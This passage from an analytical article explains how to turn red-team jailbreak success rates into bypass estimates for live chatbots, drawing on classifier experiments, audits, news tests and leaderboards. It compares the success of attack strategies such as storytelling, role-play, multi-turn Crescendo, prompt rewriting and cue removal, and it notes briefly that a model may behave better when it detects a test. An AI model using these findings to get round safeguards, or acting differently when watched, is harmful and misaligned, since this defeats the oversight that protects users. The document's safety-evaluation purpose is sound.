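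Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, the final version first uses a probe, which takes very little compute because it checks numbers the model already computes internally while it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

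Paid red-teamers attacked four versions, looking for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Classifier cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
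|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version's classifiers use 3.5% as much computing power as those in the first row. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, and describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the first row, which is the researchers' newer implementation of the old design. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so some of those flags may have been correct.

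The evidence that the final version is also the hardest to break is weaker. Testers found only one vulnerability in it, so a 95% interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest design's rate of 0.019. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

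The 86% and 4.4% figures are the share of individual prompts that produced a harmful answer. The vulnerability rates instead divide the number of broad attack strategies found by all the queries people sent while searching for them, so the two measures aren't comparable. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the other attempts were blocked, since a prompt that got answers to only one or two of the eight questions would not count.

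The figure closest to an ordinary ASR in the newer paper comes from about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges. A probe on its own let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of them. There is no matching figure for the same exchanges without a classifier, so the reduction is unknown.

### Correcting a profile for filters

A team could try to correct its prediction by scaling it down in proportion to the fall measured in one of these experiments. The invented profile from the first section gave a predicted bypass rate of 59%. Scaling that by TAP's fall on Mistral-7B, from 98% to 27%, gives about 16%. Scaling it by the fall in Anthropic's experiment, from 86% to 4.4%, gives about 3%. Both corrections come from real measurements, and a team has no good way to choose between them for a product with undisclosed filters.

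The range of subjects a filter covers matters as much as the share of jailbreaks it stops, and Anthropic's figures are only for weapons questions. For example, a filter might stop 95% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on a subject that makes up a tenth of disallowed requests. If bypass rates without the filter were the same for every subject, the filter would lower the overall rate by less than a tenth.

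Providers also choose different trade-offs for different models. Anthropic says it gave the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than those on earlier models, accepting that they would block some harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones. It says Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives no bypass rates with these descriptions, so they suggest which way to adjust published success rates but not by how much.

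All these experiments compare the same model with and without safety filters, so they don't measure the difference between an API and a web product. If a paper tested an open model on the researchers' own computers, its rates need to be corrected for the effect of filters before they can predict the bypass rate of any filtered service, including an API. If it tested a recent Claude model through Anthropic's API, the published rate probably already includes that effect, and correcting for it again would make the prediction too low.

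## What happened when published attacks were tried on live chat products?

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that 85 existing jailbreak prompts succeeded in an average of 21.12% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but in only 0.40% on Google's Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their counts of successes match these percentages only if they sent 1,700 queries per service and topic, but the design they describe implies 4,250. If they sent 4,250, every rate would be 60% lower, though GPT-3.5's would still be about 50 times Bard's. They inferred from response times that Bard and Bing Chat checked answers while the model was writing them.

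### Seventeen products in 2024

In the manual test of 17 products mentioned earlier, Unit 42's staff jailbroke every one, although Unit 42 had expected popular web products to add strong safeguards to those of the underlying models. The staff left each product on its default model and judged the answers themselves. The table gives the range of success rates across five kinds of disallowed content: self-harm, malware, hate, weapons and crime.

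| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Six single-turn strategies, average | 20.7–28.3% |
| Two multi-turn strategies, average | 39.5–54.6% |
| Storytelling (single-turn) | 52.1–73.9% |
| Role-play (single-turn) | 48.5–69.9% |
| "Do anything now" (single-turn) | 7.5–9.2% |

Storytelling, a single-turn strategy, beat both multi-turn strategies, even though multi-turn attacks look about twice as effective on average. The single-turn average is low partly because one of the six strategies, asking the model to repeat a word endlessly, is meant to leak training data and never produced disallowed content of these five kinds. Leaving it out raises the single-turn average for malware from 28.3% to 34%. Unit 42 also chose the two multi-turn strategies it had seen work best, while its single-turn set was broader, and it warns that this may bias the comparison. A 28% figure for single-turn attacks in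 a team's profile would therefore reflect Unit 42's choice of strategies as much as any property of the products.

The rates also come from fewer independent tests than attempts. For each strategy, Unit 42 wrote five prompts and replayed each one five times on every product, for a total of 425 attempts per strategy and goal. If these were all independent, the 73.9% for storytelling on malware would have a 95% interval of about four points either way. If every replay on the same product gave the same result, there would be only 85 separate results, and the interval would be about nine points either way. Even that is too narrow for storytelling in general, because all 85 results come from the same five prompts, and five stories written by someone else might do much better or worse.

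Finding every product vulnerable is weaker evidence of weak protection than it sounds, because each product faced 1,000 attempts to get disallowed content of these five kinds. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. The high average rates are better evidence that many of the products had weak protection.

Unit 42 anonymised the products, so readers can't match a result to a model. It also ran no API tests, which could have shown how much the products' own safeguards helped. Its parent company sells tools for controlling how staff use AI, and the article promotes them.

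### One jailbreak on both routes

In May and June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran the same jailbreak on web products and APIs. The comparisons described earlier did not use jailbreaks. The researchers chose ten disallowed goals, ranging from cyberbullying to terrorism, to match six kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill. They work at McGill University in Canada and support the bill.

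Steel and colleagues used Crescendo, the multi-turn attack that Unit 42 and Xin and colleagues also tested. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, played the attacker, starting with a harmless topic and escalating over up to 20 turns. A larger Qwen model scored every reply with the StrongREJECT method, and a run counted as a success once a reply scored at least 0.75 out of 1. Steel and colleagues say this threshold requires at least 4 out of 5 for both convincingness and specificity, but by their formula a 5 and a 3 would also reach it.

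On the web, Steel and colleagues used software that operated a browser logged in to a free account. They ran each goal three times in English and three times in French, giving 60 valid runs per product and route. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and add up to their total of 145 successes in 420 runs.

| Product | Model through the API | Model on the web | API successes | Web successes |
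|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | No public API | Not identified | – | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Using the API rates to predict the web rates would have given an average of 42% for the three products with both, compared with an observed average of 37%. The prediction would have been 23 points too high for ChatGPT and 5 points too low for both Gemini and Claude, so the errors partly cancel in the average. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for ChatGPT's drop from API to web would be about 6 to 41 points, while chance could easily explain the differences for Gemini and Claude.

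The drop for ChatGPT is real for these requests, but its cause is unclear. The web product mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the model's effect from that of the product's safeguards. The smaller model could raise or lower the result, because it might be easier to trick but might also give vaguer answers, which this judge scores lower. Claude is the only product that ran the same named model on both routes, but five successes in 120 runs are too few to show much about the difference. The API requests also went through OpenRouter, the intermediary that Scarso and colleagues stopped using because it changed their scores.

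ChatGPT's web product was stricter than the API on some subjects but not all. Requests for help making fake intimate images of a real person succeeded in all six runs on both the web and the API. Cyberbullying requests succeeded in six of six runs through the API and four of six on the web. On the other four subjects together, the attack succeeded in 25 of 48 runs through the API and 13 of 48 on the web. All four successful runs on Claude's web product involved intimate images. These figures are rough because some subjects had only six runs per route, but they suggest that scaling all API rates down by a single factor would predict web rates poorly for individual subjects.

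Meta AI's low rate came mostly from a filter that blocked 87% of the runs, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Each run stopped at the first block or success, so all three successes came from the roughly eight runs that were not blocked. The product may be much easier to bypass once a conversation gets past the filter, but eight runs are too few to tell. Steel and colleagues did not test how often ordinary users run into the same blocks.

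Steel and colleagues discarded about 42% of the attempted runs because the attacker model had spoiled them, for instance by writing in the wrong language. A run that lasts 20 turns gives the attacker more chances to make such a mistake than one that succeeds in two, so the discarded runs may include more failures than successes, which would make all the published rates too high. However, they also switched off the original Crescendo attack's ability to go back and retry after a refusal, which probably made the rates lower.

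The judge scored up to 20 replies per run but recorded only one success in Claude's 60 API runs, so it can't have marked refusals as successes very often. It could still have counted too many vague answers from the other products as successes, but human reviewers who read the transcripts found few errors.

### Repeated attempts and new versions

The same attack on the same goal often worked in one run and failed in another. On each route, each product was tested on 20 combinations of goal and language, with three runs of each. The three runs had mixed results in 50% of the combinations for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT, compared with 5% for Claude and 10% for Meta AI. Part of the variation comes from the attacker, which wrote new messages for every run.

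A person willing to start three conversations would succeed considerably more often than the per-run rates in the table suggest. Across both routes, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, or 50%. Given the number of successes and split results, at least one of the three runs must have succeeded in 25 to 29 of the 40 combinations, or 63% to 73%. For Gemini, the rate rises from 64% of single runs to between 83% and 98% of combinations.

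Google released a new Flash model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the whole API test. The overall success rate was 58% for the old model and 62% for the new one, but results for some subjects and languages changed much more. Successes on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The success rate rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French. A profile built on the old model would have predicted the new model's overall rate well, but not its rates for particular subjects.

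### Which model answers in ChatGPT?

The model a product uses can matter as much as its filters. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a test of one jailbreak prompt on five OpenAI models. The reporters asked an innocuous question, added the jailbreak, and then asked a question the model would normally refuse to answer, such as how to make a poison.

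| OpenAI model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, combined | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

At the time, ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after 10 messages in five hours, and Plus subscribers after 160 messages in three hours. If the test's rates held in the product, a free user who sent 20 such requests in five hours would get disallowed answers to about a quarter of them. GPT-5 refused every request, so a prediction based only on its result would be 0%. In the later audit, the free account got a small model for most of its ChatGPT conversations, so this probably happens often to free users.

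GPT-5's refusal of all 20 requests does not show that its bypass rate is near zero, because a model that complied 10% of the time would still refuse 20 requests in a row about 12% of the time. NBC News also did not report whether it used the ChatGPT app or the API, how many attempts the two "mini" models had, or how it judged whether an answer was a success. The test is good evidence that OpenAI's models differed greatly, but weaker evidence of ChatGPT's bypass rate.

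Some of the 243 successes might not count as bypasses, because the answers would not have helped an attacker. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers that gpt-oss-120b gave to questions about biological weapons. Many steps seemed correct, but the answers appeared to combine different sources and probably would not have worked as complete instructions.

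The jailbreak also failed on other companies' models. When NBC News tried it on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all of them declined to answer questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. NBC News kept its prompt secret because OpenAI did not seem to have fixed the problem, so these results can't be compared with a published success rate.

### Tests that used no jailbreak

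Campaigners and journalists have also tested live products by posing as vulnerable or dangerous users. Most of these tests use plain requests or simple excuses, so they measure something different from a jailbreak's success rate. They are still useful because a profile made up only of attack classes leaves out plain requests.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, created three ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and used them to send 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH reports that its researchers could easily get round refusals by claiming that the information was for a friend or a presentation.

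CCDH's best-known result, from its full report *Fake friend*, is that 53% of ChatGPT's responses (638 of 1,200) were harmful. But CCDH got those responses by sending each prompt 20 times through the API, so it applied an API rate to a web product, as a team does when it uses a refusal profile. According to Global News, Associated Press reporters read more than three hours of the researchers' conversations with ChatGPT and found that it typically gave warnings and then detailed, personalised plans. This confirms that harmful answers occurred in those conversations, but not that they made up 53% of responses on the web.

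A larger test by CCDH and CNN used live accounts on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the researchers ran 18 scenarios involving violent attacks and analysed 720 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

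Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports a 97% rate for Meta AI in this test. About six months later, Crescendo succeeded in 5% of runs on the same product. The drop is not a reliable measure of any change in the product's safety, because the two tests defined success differently. CCDH and CNN counted advice such as places to target and types of weapon, some of which a product might also give in response to an innocent question, while the McGill audit required a convincing and specific answer to an explicitly harmful goal. Meta may also have changed its model or filters in the meantime. Google told CCDH and CNN that they had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

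Evidence from real users is even harder to turn into a bypass rate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had made such requests since summer 2025 and that some received step-by-step guides. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many requests these users made and how many ChatGPT refused.

### Comparison with published rates

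Crescendo is the only attack in these tests whose success rate can be even roughly compared with published rates. Unit 42 measured a 43.2% success rate for it across the five kinds of disallowed content, and Xin and colleagues measured 43% on GPT-4o without an added filter. The match may be a coincidence, because Unit 42 didn't name the models behind the 17 products it tested, and the two teams used different requests and judges.

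Papers on other multi-turn attacks report much higher rates. Steel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rahman and colleagues with success rates of up to 98% against leading models. Using 98% to predict the audit's results would have overestimated the rate by 31 points for Gemini's web product and 91 points for Claude's. Differences between the attacks may explain part of the gap, since Rahman and colleagues used several cooperating attacker models and the audit used one that could not go back and retry.

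Low rates on a live product can also depend on which attacks are tried. Many of the 85 prompts that almost always failed on Bard and Bing Chat in 2023 had been written for ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite them, rewarding versions that worked on several services. The rewritten prompts succeeded in 14.51% of attempts on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat.

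## When is a product easier to bypass than the published figure suggests?

A product that blocks nearly every known jailbreak can still fail when somebody revises the attack. Deng and colleagues' rewritten prompts succeeded on Bard about 36 times as often as the originals, and the TAP attack's success rate on a filtered Mistral-7B tripled once the attack could use the filter's decisions. In *STACK*, a 2026 paper for the AAAI conference on AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that naive tests with existing attacks could overestimate the robustness of layered defences.

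A low success rate for static attacks shows how a product handles people who copy a jailbreak from a paper or a forum, but it is weak evidence of how the product would handle a skilled person who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company replaced its older jailbreak benchmark, based on StrongREJECT, with a multi-turn test in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate.

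### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of testing. The institute's staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. They found one in every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced answers that broke the company's policies and were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The complaint that many published "successes" are useless answers therefore applies less to these results.

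Bypassing safeguards now takes more effort, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert bypassed the older one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

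A success percentage hides or exaggerates this difference. The two systems look equally weak if a paper reports the best attack on each, but the newer one may look almost unbreakable if the paper reports only the public attack. Neither figure would show that an expert needed most of a working day to break the newer system.

A more recent figure, from April 2026, concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. It produced disallowed content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. In separate tests by outside red-teamers, the final set-up blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. This is good evidence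 that OpenAI fixed known attacks, but weaker evidence about whether another six hours of expert work would find new ones.

Persistence matters as well as skill. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes the institute's staff asking a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, and a test that asked only once would have recorded that refusal. The staff then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave detailed instructions.

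### Effort as a measure

Effort matters to the bypass rate because it affects how many people ever obtain a working jailbreak. Let *s* be the share of disallowed requests that come from people who have one, *u* the success rate of those requests, and *c* the success rate of everyone else's. Then

bypass rate = *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Tests of old, static attacks can at best estimate how often ordinary users succeed, and the overall bypass rate can be much higher. Suppose 199 people each send two disallowed requests, and 3% of those requests succeed. One other person finds a universal jailbreak and sends 100 requests, of which 95 succeed. The overall bypass rate is about 21%, and that one person accounts for almost nine in ten of the bypasses.

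*s* could be large if finding a jailbreak takes ten minutes, but it is probably small if finding one takes an expert seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, though, everyone else needs only minutes to use it until the provider fixes the problem. The institute broke the older of its two systems so quickly in this way.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave further times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The table combines these times with the comparison above.

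| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The same model can take 30 times as long to jailbreak on one subject as on another. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak, even in a category the provider had tried to protect.

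A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that models' scores on a test of advanced science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes improvements in robustness mainly to the work companies put into their defences.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and each published time seems to come from one search by one team. Attackers also get better, so if the institute's staff are more skilled than a year earlier, an unchanged time of six hours would mean the safeguards had improved. The institute adds that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

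FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measures effort in money instead. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of four leading models using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, across five subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

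| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Skill can matter a lot even when the techniques are old. If each attack counts at most once, 1.8% of the random attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. A profile built on the random attacks would badly understate what a competent person could do with the same published methods. Costs also varied by subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok's weakest subject cost only $24 to break.

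The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that 1,500 attacks of this type failed on each, but a universal jailbreak could still exist. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by a researcher behind the FAR.AI tests, reports that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI describes its own standard as a minimum.

These measures of effort may overstate the danger on a web page. Sending 3,000 automated prompts at Wang and colleagues' pace would take 60 hours. OpenAI may also restrict or ban accounts that show signs of cyber misuse, although its thresholds vary between products. Neither obstacle does much to stop someone who develops a jailbreak elsewhere and pastes it into the chat page, if it still works there.

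### Long conversations

Most published success rates come from one message or a short exchange, but people can talk to a chat product for hours. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

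Later figures suggest the problem was substantial in difficult cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but a score can't rise by 50% if it starts above 67%, so at least a third of the answers in the self-harm test fell short before the update. If the 50% means percentage points, at least half did. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations would be much lower.

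The company's evidence concerns people in distress or planning violence, not people using jailbreaks to get malware or fraudulent letters. Longer conversations could plausibly weaken safeguards on those subjects too. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the web version of GPT-4o lost its extra caution after about 15 turns, although those tests also concerned distress and delusion. But a longer conversation also gives a filter more chances to block something. For most disallowed subjects, the net effect of length on the bypass rate is unknown.

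### Memory, tools, routing and updates

A short API test also leaves out parts of the product that carry information between conversations. OpenAI found that a request may look harmless in one chat but worrying in light of an earlier one. It therefore has a model write "safety summaries", brief notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time, separately from its general memory. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries and accompanying training improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

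In May 2026, this work covered only those two subjects, though OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A tester who opens a new account for every attempt would miss the summaries and could overestimate the bypass rate for the subjects those summaries cover. The idea that general memory makes jailbreaks easier is still conjecture.

Tools let attackers reach a model through the web pages and documents it reads. These may contain hidden instructions meant to override those of the user or developer, which is called prompt injection. An API call without tools isn't exposed to this attack. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 against known injections through connectors, the features that link a model to outside services. But many injections aim to misdirect an innocent user's assistant, so they aren't evidence that tools help a user obtain disallowed content.

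Routing to another model is well documented and can raise or lower the bypass rate. ChatGPT switches to a smaller model after a user reaches a usage limit, which could raise the rate, as the NBC News results suggest. But OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models to make the answers safer.

Providers can also update a product before they explain the change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update the company had already made to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. A rate of such responses measured before the update would be roughly three to five times too high after it.

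A new version of a model can be worse than the last on particular subjects. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking gave no disallowed answers about extremism, while GPT-5.5 gave them in 7.5% of cases, though it did slightly better on harassment. OpenAI says most of the declines were not statistically significant. It also traced an apparent decline on hate to translation requests that did not break its rules, so some of the changes reflect the test more than the model.

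OpenAI finds production conditions hard to reproduce even with access to real conversations, and an outside team with a list of single prompts has far less information. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would give disallowed answers, OpenAI took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write the final reply. It warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases, partly because people use the model in a range of contexts.

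### Blunt requests in test sets

The wording of the test requests can also make a published success rate too low. Many test sets contain requests with obviously harmful wording, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". A real person with the same aim has good reason to phrase the request more carefully. If a model refuses partly because of the obvious wording, it will refuse the test requests more often than it refuses that person's.

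Researchers tested this in 2026 with AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set. A language model rewrote the requests to remove these triggering cues while keeping the harmful aim and relevant details. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical in the real world.

| Test set | Average success rate, original wording | Average success rate, cues removed |
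|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 4% | About 88% |
| HarmBench | About 11% | About 81% |

Removing giveaway words doesn't explain all of this very large rise, because the rewriting also moved some requests from the real world into invented settings. This resembles the storytelling attacks that worked well in Unit 42's tests. The judge also had to decide whether advice given for an invented setting would work in reality, and any leniency there would inflate the figures in the second column.

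Blunt test requests cause the largest error in a refusal profile's row for plain requests, which use no jailbreak. A team that filled in that row with a 4% success rate measured on AdvBench would assume that plain requests almost never succeed, but many users may word theirs more tactfully and succeed more often. The effect on the other rows is less clear because many jailbreaks already disguise the request. Corrections for safety filters could also be affected, since a filter may detect blunt requests more often than carefully worded ones.

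AdvBench also contains many similar requests. Over 70% of them scored above 0.9 on a measure of similarity to other requests in the set, and more than 11% scored above 0.99. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so a long list of refusals may represent only a few independent tests.

### Why the errors need not cancel

The errors push a profile in both directions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

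| Source of error | Likely effect on the predicted bypass rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges, or many tries counted as one | Too high | Measured |
| Filters missing from the original test | Too high | Measured, but the size varies widely |
| Old or small target models | Usually too high | Measured |
| Skilled attackers who adapt | Too low | Measured as effort, not as a share of requests |
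| Blunt wording in test sets | Too low, mainly for plain requests | Measured together with a change of setting |
| Long conversations | Too low for self-harm, unclear elsewhere | Provider's statement and tests |
| Memory, tools, routing and updates | Either direction | Features documented, effect on jailbreaks mostly unknown |

The invented profile predicted a bypass rate of 59%, and correcting it with Anthropic's filter results gave about 3%. Suppose 3% is right for most people and that those with a universal jailbreak succeed 95% of the time. By the formula above, the two effects would cancel out, making 59% correct, only if about 61% of all disallowed requests came from people with a working jailbreak. If 1% did, the true rate would be about 4%, and if 20% did, about 21%.

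Even at 61%, the profile would be right only on average. It would be 56 points too high for people without a jailbreak and 36 points too low for people with one. The error also varies by subject, so a profile that is far too high for biological weapons could be too low for a carefully worded request on a subject the filters don't cover.

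## How can a red-team result be extrapolated to a live product?

No general correction factor can adjust a red-team profile to match a live product, so a team needs at least a small sample from the product itself. Sixty requests are enough to rule out a predicted bypass rate like 59%, if the team decides beforehand what to measure and keeps good records.

Some red-team results can't be converted into a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, an example showing that a system can misbehave. An expert who finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours has proved that people can bypass the product's safeguards, but there is no count of comparable attempts from which to calculate a rate.

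### Choosing the quantity

A bypass rate per attempt suits a team that wants to compare products or track one product over time. If the concern is a determined user, a better measure is the share of requests that get through at least once in a fixed number of tries. A provider that wants to know how much disallowed content its service delivers needs the number of bypasses per million conversations.

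OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model the company released in September 2026, describes a jailbreak test modeled on a determined user. The attacker gets up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

A product can look safer when judged by the attacker's success rate per attempt than by the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In a test of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions planted in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The success rate per attempt therefore fell from about 4% to 0.2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%, which is still high. The same arithmetic applies to jailbreak bypass rates, though real attempts are rarely independent.

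The number of bypasses per million conversations is 1,000,000 × *d* × *b*, where *d* is the average number of disallowed requests per conversation and *b* is the bypass rate. If one conversation in 500 contains one disallowed request and 10% of those requests succeed, there are 200 bypasses per million conversations. Outsiders can estimate *b* for the requests they choose, but only the provider can measure *d* or see which requests people send.

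### Setting up the test

For each attempt, the team should record the time, the account type, the model name on the web page, the API identifier, the system prompt, and whether search, memory and fallback were on. The match between the web product and the API will still be approximate because model versions are hidden, a problem Wang and colleagues also had.

The team should also keep every response and verdict, not just the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for part of their argument because existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

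A team should send the same request to the web chat and the API within seconds, each time in a new chat. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it should leave memory and search as ordinary users have them if it wants to predict ordinary use. In a multi-turn attack, the two conversations diverge after the first reply, so the team can't keep the text identical, but it can keep the goal, the attacker model and the maximum number of turns the same.

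Testing can also change how the product behaves towards the tester. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more, and on a wider range of subjects, for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Someone who sends 60 jailbreaks from one account may therefore face a stricter model by the end than an ordinary user would on a first attempt. Sending the requests in random order stops this from distorting the results for one attack class more than another. Spreading them over several accounts, if the provider agrees, would reduce the overall distortion.

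A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, a concern evaluators raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Requests copied from a well-known test set are probably easier to detect as tests than requests worded like a real user's.

Before scoring, the team should remove anything that reveals whether an answer came from the web product or the API, such as citations, formatting and notices about a change of model, and shuffle the answers. Wang and colleagues reduced web answers to plain text and graded web and API answers with the same software. Human reviewers agreed with the software's grades on 98.7% of the 1,280 results they checked. Most of those questions had a fixed correct answer, though, and it is harder to judge whether an answer delivers usable disallowed content. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting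 a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

### Sixty requests on a live product

Suppose an authorized team draws 60 distinct requests in the same proportions as the invented profile and tries each one once on the web product. The profile predicts about 35 bypasses, but human judges find six.

| Attack class | Requests | Predicted bypasses | Observed bypasses | Observed rate | 95% interval |
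|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 1 | 3% | 1–17% |
| B | 18 | 9 | 4 | 22% | 9–45% |
| C | 12 | 2.4 | 1 | 8% | 1–35% |
| Total | 60 | 35.4 | 6 | **10%** | **5–20%** |

These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the usual "plus or minus" interval when a sample is small or the rate is near zero. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent requests, with *z* = 1.96 for 95%, the limits are

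[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 60, this gives an interval of 4.7% to 20.1%. The profile's 59% is far outside it, so the team should replace that figure with 10% and quote the interval. At one disallowed request per 500 conversations, the interval implies about 90 to 400 bypasses per million conversations, compared with 1,180 under the profile's rate.

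The correction applies to this product with this mix of attacks, on the dates of the test and with one attempt per request. The profile's prediction was about six times the observed rate, but dividing another product's prediction by six would assume that its model and filters fail in the same way. Even on the same product, if class B made up 80% of attempts and the other two classes 10% each, the observed rates would give an overall rate of 19% instead of 10%.

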